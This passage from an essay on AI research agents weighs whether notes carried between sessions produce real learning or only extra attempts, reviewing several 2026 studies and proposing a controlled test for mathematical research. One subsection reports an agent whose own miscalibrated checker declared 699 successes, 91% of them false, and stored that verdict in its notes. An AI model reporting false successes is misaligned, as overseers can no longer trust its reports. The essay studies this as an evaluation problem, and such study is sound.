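In one case the prompting seems to have resembled Rybin's. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture after telling it not to give up. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of closed loops uses every link exactly twice. If encouragement was enough, the model could already have continued but had been stopping too early, a problem that stored notes would not have fixed.

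### Whether longer runs make a record unnecessary

These successes support an argument against building elaborate memories. Each new model can do more in one run. Notes take effort to write and check, can preserve mistakes, and may lead a later session back into a dead end. A plain notebook did as well as a graph on eight First Proof problems, and Astra needed only one attempt to solve a problem on which Ansatz had accumulated claims without solving it. On this view, by the time a team has built a good research record for today's model, the next model will solve the problem from scratch.

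One reply is that we mostly hear about the conversations that worked. If 1,000 people each ask a model to settle an open problem and only one succeeds, the public sees only that conversation. OpenAI, for example, has not reported the number of Astra's failures. Rybin's conversation shows that a model could disprove Goemans's conjecture in one session, but a mathematician with a different problem can't infer from it whether to expect success after one session or a thousand.

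A record can also reduce the number of tokens needed. In the metric geometry problem, Ansatz used about 183 million tokens before the pause and 98 million after it. A fresh attempt that had to repeat all the earlier work would have used about 281 million, almost three times as many as the continuation, though it might have found a shorter route. A record saves tokens when the earlier work was on a route to the answer, but nobody knows at the time whether it was. On the probability problem, continuing from a saved state for another 240 million tokens did not produce a full solution.

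Some problems are also too large for one run. The Grothendieck project was too big for any context window, and Lin and colleagues used Colosseum to write proof drafts of 46 and 75 pages for two solutions to the even case of Knuth's problem. An agent has to store work of that length in parts, and when it revises one part, it needs to know the assumptions made in the others. Once a job exceeds the context window, the agent faces the same note-taking difficulties as it would across separate runs, though a company may describe the job as one long run.

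Whether a record of earlier work helps therefore depends more on the kind of answer a problem has than on how long the problem has been open. Goemans's conjecture was open for over 25 years, yet its counterexample has only seven points and three decisive comparisons. A model can find something like that in one session, and anyone can check it. A record is much more useful for a proof that needs several hard new lemmas, or for a problem like Lackenby's, where the person who supplied the missing step first had to be able to read the failed attempt.

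### Tao since March

Tao's public comments on AI have become more favourable since he spoke to Patel. He once compared the models to "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" research assistants, but by May The Decoder described his latest remarks as far more positive. Both that change and the declaration he signed in September concerned how much the models can solve.

The Ansatz paper is the most relevant text on partial progress because Tao is one of its nine senior authors. It opens with the point that a lemma from an abandoned approach may later make a proof possible, and argues that a final answer alone cannot preserve the state of a research project. Jiang and colleagues say that their continued runs directly demonstrate persistence across sessions, and that this persistence occurs entirely in external memory while the model's parameters stay fixed.

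The paper has thirty authors, so these sentences may not reflect Tao's own view. But they are compatible with what he told Patel about new sessions, because the memory is outside the model.

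## Tests that separate learning from extra attempts

Notes that survive from one session to the next do not necessarily help the next one. The most direct way to measure their value is to run the same system twice on the same tasks in the same order, once normally and once as a memory-wiped control, with its notes erased before each task. If $r_t$ is the score on task $t$, the gain from accumulation over $N$ tasks is

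$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(r_t^{\text{notes}} - r_t^{\text{wiped}}\right)$$

This holds only if both runs use the same amount of computation. An easy task raises both scores equally, so it does not affect the gain.

### An example with three attempts

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of equally hard problems in one attempt and 55% with notes and three sessions per problem. Three independent attempts without notes would solve 48.8%, so extra attempts account for about 29 points of the 35-point gain and the notes for about 6.

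Even those 6 points could disappear if writing and rereading the notes uses as many tokens as another attempt. The control should then get four attempts, and it would solve 59%, more than the system with notes.

Running the control is also better than calculating its score, because real problems are not equally hard. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 20%, but three attempts would solve only 39.2% of the problems. If a system with notes reached 55%, the notes would account for about 16 points, and the system would have solved some problems that fresh attempts never solve.

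A 6-point gain can easily be luck. If the two runs' results were independent, a test would need about 500 problems for a difference of this size to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Using the same problems in both runs reduces that number, but a test on ten research problems still could not detect a 6-point gain.

Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the control's room for improvement. In the first example, that is 6 points out of a possible 51, or about 12%. Their benchmark has six sequences of related tasks, such as 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the largest gain, 25.4%, when the harness kept the whole conversation in the context window. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it maintained itself. The most expensive system kept a playbook of lessons and gained 8.6%. The formula does not adjust for cost, so these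 are not gains at equal computation.

### One long session or three short ones

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether robot agents learn from experience or only try more often. In the main simulated tests, a language model with fixed weights writes a program to control a robot arm, runs it, and revises it after failures. When the time is up, a separate judge runs the final program from ten starting positions the agent has not seen.

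Each agent works in three ways with the same total time per task. In the first, it has one long session and starts with nothing saved. In the second, it has three fresh sessions, each a third as long, and the harness keeps the program that did best on a validation test. In the third, it has one long session and a library of code and notes from earlier tasks. If $V$, $B$ and $L$ are the success rates for these three conditions, then

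$$L - B = (V - B) + (L - V)$$

The first bracket is the benefit of continuing to work instead of restarting, and the second is the benefit of the library. The table gives success rates, as percentages, on RoboLab, the hardest of the five groups of tasks. The long session lasts two hours and the short ones 40 minutes each. (A fifth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did not finish the tasks with a library because its provider retired it.)

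| Model | Median time to first success | Three short sessions | One long session | Long session with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 minutes | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 minutes | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 minutes | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36 minutes | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini typically had their first success within 40 minutes, and did slightly better with three short sessions than with one long one. Opus and Kimi usually needed more than 40 minutes, and did better with the long session.

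Kimi's advantage of almost 24 points in long sessions does not show that it learned much during them. It submitted a program in 68% of its long sessions but only 10% of its short ones, where it often ran out of time before it had anything to test. On a group of tasks with hidden hardware faults, Opus scored 66 points higher in long sessions, but its first success typically came after 28 minutes and the short sessions lasted only 20. Giving the short sessions the same total budget therefore does not make them a fair control if each attempt is too short to finish.

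### When an inherited library helped

The library helped most when a model could already do some of the tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues compared 25 combinations of model and task group. When the model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time on its own, the library added 12 points on average. When the model's success rate was above 80%, there was little left to gain, and the library added 0.9 points. The library added 3 points when the rate was below 30%, where models saved little of value and rarely reused what they saved. This is discouraging for open problems, because a model's success rate on most of them is close to zero.

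Success on another attempt can easily be mistaken for learning. In 276 combinations of model and task, two runs without a library failed completely. A run with a library had at least some success in 32.5% of these cases, but a third run without one succeeded in 22.5%, so the library accounts for only about 10 percentage points.

The contents of the library mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol's own library lowered its success rate on RoboLab from 46.9% to 42.4%, but it reached 60.6% with a library written by Opus and 55.7% with Kimi's. GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly saved recipes for locating objects, and it kept adjusting thresholds from earlier tasks after they had failed in a new scene. Kimi had saved more general routines for gripping things. Exchanging libraries is a useful test because the model and the tasks stay the same.

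General routines were also more useful on new tasks than complete solutions to old ones. Opus once wrote a routine for gripping a bowl by its rim, because the bowl was wider than the gripper, and 66 later programs imported it. Another experiment tested four successive versions of one of Opus's programs on twelve scenes that the agent had never explored. The success rate rose from 5.8% with the first version to 22.5% with the last. In these scenes, the last version succeeded 52% of the time on tasks that needed only routines already known to work, and 1% of the time on tasks that needed an untested routine. Similarly, a library of lemmas might make a proof much easier if it contains the right ones, but help little if the main one is missing.

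These results are limited evidence of accumulation because the researchers matched the conditions by time rather than computation and ran each only three times. The robot tasks also let an agent test a program within minutes, which is rarely possible for an idea about an open problem.

### A false success that later sessions inherited

In a separate experiment, agents practised without instructions or a judge, so they had to decide for themselves whether they had placed an object correctly. In one Opus run, the agent wrote a program in its first session to check this and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. Only three of these were failures, and nothing had moved in any of them, so the calibration included no attempts in which something moved but the placement still failed.

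It later reported 699 successes, of which 637 (91%) were false. Each false report ended the attempt, so the robot didn't try another grasp. The agent also saved the false verdict in its notes as a fact, and it carried over to every later session. This run's final success rate was 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

A real success can also lead an agent to keep a wrong belief. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that cleared the first level of a game on the theory that the game contained pushable boxes, then failed the second level by relying on the same theory. A record of only the levels cleared would have made the theory look correct.

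A memory-wiped control can expose this kind of damage, because the gain becomes negative when the notes do more harm than good. The control doesn't show which note is bad, so someone still has to read the notes or test the system with some of them removed.

### Puzzles that return with a new grid

Continual-ARC, the grid-puzzle test that penalizes each worked example and wrong answer, includes a memory-wiped control in its scoring. Lenton and colleagues use a sequence of 200 puzzles in which each of 25 hidden rules appears eight times. The gap between two appearances of a rule is usually short but can be as long as 141 puzzles. The grid is new each time, so a model can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer.

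The control works through the same sequence, but everything it has stored is deleted before each puzzle. Lenton and colleagues then calculate the share of the possible saving that the system achieved:

$$\text{share learned} = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

Here $U_0$ is the control's average cost and $U$ is the cost with storage. $U^*$ is the cost with perfect memory, which equals the control's cost when a rule first appears and is zero after that. If $U_0$, $U$ and $U^*$ are 25%, 15% and 5% of the maximum, the system has learned half of what it could. The share is negative if storage makes the results worse.

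At the end of the sequence, the researchers froze the system's notes and tested it on new puzzles with familiar and unfamiliar rules. They tested an agent harness called prime-agent with several models. Keeping notes did not measurably reduce the cost with the small model Qwen3.5-9B. With the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, it reduced the cost on familiar rules by 25% over three runs. When the researchers told GLM to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples and save it, the cost fell by 74%. With GPT-6 Luna, notes did not measurably reduce the cost in three different harnesses as supplied, but reduced it by 62% to 72% with similar instructions. The models could use notes well, but did not write the right ones without these instructions.

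GLM's result without those instructions also had another cause, which was the retrieval failure that Lorica reported. The harness chose which notes to display before it knew which puzzle was coming, so the stored rule reached GLM on only 40 of 154 occasions. The full records show what happened in each case:

| | Returns | Solved | Average cost, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness displayed the rule | 40 | 40 | 10.6% |
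| Harness did not display the rule | 114 | 108 | 23.7% |

When it returned to familiar rules, the memory-wiped control had an average cost of 24.7%, about the same as GLM's when the harness didn't display the rule. The notes therefore seem to have worked well when GLM saw them. The comparison isn't perfect, because GLM had written up to nine notes about some rules, which probably gave those rules more chances to appear. But without a record of what GLM read, the overall saving of 25% would have given a misleading impression of the notes.

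GLM's notes may also have helped slightly with unfamiliar rules. The first run showed no saving, but across 33 tests in three runs, the average saving was 8%, with a margin of error from 3% to 12%. This is some evidence that notes can improve work on new problems, though the effect took many repetitions to detect.

Good notes did not give a weaker model the same benefit. In one version, GLM worked through the whole sequence, solved 98% of the puzzles and wrote the notes for Qwen. When both models had instructions for using the notes, Qwen saved 34% on familiar rules but nothing on unfamiliar ones. It still saved nothing on unfamiliar rules when every request included a letter of advice from GLM.

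Wiping the memory does not always produce a fair baseline. With no notes, Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the prime-agent harness, compared with 31 without the harness. Its score could therefore rise just because it got better at operating the harness. Training its weights raised the number solved to between 47 and 52, which is more than better use of the harness alone would explain. Lenton and colleagues check for this problem by also testing the model outside the harness when they verify a result.

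### Why learning a user's preferences is different

A test can have a proper no-memory control and still measure something other than insight. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 users who bring problems in mathematics, logic, medicine and other subjects to an assistant. Each user has 20 sessions per set of problems, with a different problem in each session. Each user also has three preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as putting the main points at the end of an answer.

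The simulated user keeps a draft solution and updates it only when the assistant's reply is both helpful and in the style the user prefers. If the style is wrong, the user states the preference instead of updating the draft. After each session, the assistant writes down what it has learned about the user. With these notes, most of the assistants solved more problems in shorter conversations.

This gain is real, but the notes can produce it without containing any mathematics. A note saying that a user likes short explanations can raise the score on an algebra problem, because the user then accepts help that the model could already give. A note explaining how to solve last week's problem would help only if the next problem were similar.

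Mehri and colleagues also tested assistants that received the user's true preferences from the start, and the assistants that had to learn them did almost as well. The useful information was therefore largely a list of preferences. This result provides little evidence about whether a failed proof could help with the next attempt.

### Using past experiments to choose new ones

The system that worked on the Grothendieck constant was weak at one part of research, choosing what to try next. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, test whether records of past experiments help with such choices, using experiments on ways to train and run language models. Before an experiment, Claude Opus 5 predicts how much a proposed change, such as a different learning-rate schedule, will improve the result.

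The researchers had 2,653 records from nine research environments, each with its own model, data and evaluation method. The records took about 172,000 hours on H100 chips to produce. The researchers scored the predictions by comparing the predicted order of the changes with the actual order. A score of 1 means the two orders matched exactly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Source of the records | Score without records | Score with records |
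|---|---|---|
| The same environment | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Other environments | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The two rows cover different experiments, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For the second row, the researchers removed every change they planned to test, and any close variant, from the records, so Opus could not look up how the same change had worked elsewhere.

A simple statistical method that relied on the most similar past experiments scored 0.36 in the second case, worse than Opus without records. For example, variations on an optimiser called Muon had mostly helped in other environments, so the method predicted that one would help in an environment called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made its results worse, as Opus had predicted even without records. Past results were useful across environments only when the model could judge whether they applied.

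Better predictions also led to better choices. When Opus chose three of 16 possible experiments, records from other environments halved the average loss from missing the best experiment, although they did not help in one of the five environments. In a longer test, an agent chose 24 experiments over several rounds. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when it started with records from the same environment, and 11.6% larger when it started with records from other environments.

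Records also made more difference than the choice of model. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on one environment, and the weakest model with records scored higher (0.638) than the strongest model without them (0.621). This counts against the argument that better models will soon make records unnecessary, at least for experiments whose results are hard to predict from general knowledge.

This study addresses Tao's question about related problems more directly than the preference test does, because results from one environment improved decisions in another while the model's weights stayed fixed. However, similar changes often make sense in several environments, and each record contained a measured outcome, which a failed proof seldom provides so clearly. The 24-experiment test also did not count the computing time used to produce the records. That is reasonable for a laboratory that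 has already done the work, but the comparison did not hold total computation equal.

### A test on unsolved problems

A test of accumulation in mathematical research would need to combine these controls. The organisers would choose several groups of related unsolved problems, so that a model could not succeed by recalling a published proof. A fresh session should sometimes be able to solve these problems, because the test could not distinguish between two systems if neither solved any. A pilot study could identify suitable problems, and the organisers could keep its solutions private until the main test was over.

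The system would then work on the problems under four conditions:

| Condition | What each new session reads | What the comparison with full notes measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full notes | The problem and the system's own notes | |
| Wiped | Only the problem | The total gain from the notes |
| Irrelevant notes | The problem and equally long notes from an unrelated project | Whether the content matters, or only the extra text |
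| One note removed | The problem and all notes except one that a later step used | The contribution of that note |

Every condition would have the same token budget, including tokens spent writing and rereading notes. Sessions in the wiped condition would have to be long enough to finish a proof. The organisers should also check that the notes have been deleted. In some of Lenton and colleagues' runs, a fault after restarts left material from the previous puzzle in 66 of 15,692 cases that should have started empty.

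To find a note worth removing, the harness would log what each session reads and which later steps use it. Use is easy to trace for a saved program or a lemma in Lean, because the new work refers to it by name, but harder to trace for advice about why an approach failed. A model could list the notes behind each decision, but the list might be wrong, and the model might have had the same idea without them.

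Removing the note would test this more reliably. The organisers could restore the project to its state just before an important session, then rerun that session 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the system found the key idea in 12 runs with the note and 3 without it, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They should also choose some sessions at random in advance, since testing only successful ones would exaggerate how often notes help.

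After the main runs, the organisers would freeze the notes and give the system new problems, some related to the old ones and some not. For a project on the Grothendieck constant, a natural related problem would be the complex version of the constant. The wiped control should receive any theorems the project proved, since another mathematician could read them in a paper. Any advantage for the system with notes would then have to come from something other than those theorems.

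The organisers would log every message from a human helper, because a person who has read the notes can pass on their content in a single hint. It would be simpler to fix the messages in advance, for example by asking every version to look for a common cause after six failures. The organisers would also have to publish every run and its cost, including the failures, so that readers could tell a reliable gain from one lucky project.

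The result would count as accumulation if the system with its own notes clearly did better than both the wiped control and the system with irrelevant notes, and if removing important notes made it do worse. If it also improved on related problems, that would be evidence of the insight that Tao said models do not carry into new sessions. If it improved only on the original problems, the notes would have preserved progress without improving the system's skill.

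It would be evidence against accumulation if fresh attempts did equally well with the same budget, or if irrelevant notes helped just as much. Finding no clear difference would not be enough if the test was small, because it could easily miss a gain of 6 points, or if hardly any version solved anything.

Published studies have run parts of this test. Moalla and colleagues compared one continuing attempt with fresh attempts on open Erdős problems and reported the costs, but they used only problems that every system had solved before. Jiang and colleagues removed parts of Ansatz's memory but never all of it. No published study appears to have rerun a mathematical research project without a note that had contributed to its result, or to have replaced the project's notes with irrelevant ones. Nor does any appear to have run the test on related unsolved problems, in which a control with its memory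 wiped also receives the finished theorems.

The cheapest first test would be to rerun a single session. In the Grothendieck project, the model found the inequality behind the new lower bound in session 56, after diagnosing in session 55 why earlier arguments had failed. At the project's average of about $22 per session, rerunning session 56 40 times, half of them without that diagnosis, would cost roughly $900. The researchers would need the same model and a copy of the notes as they stood before session 56.
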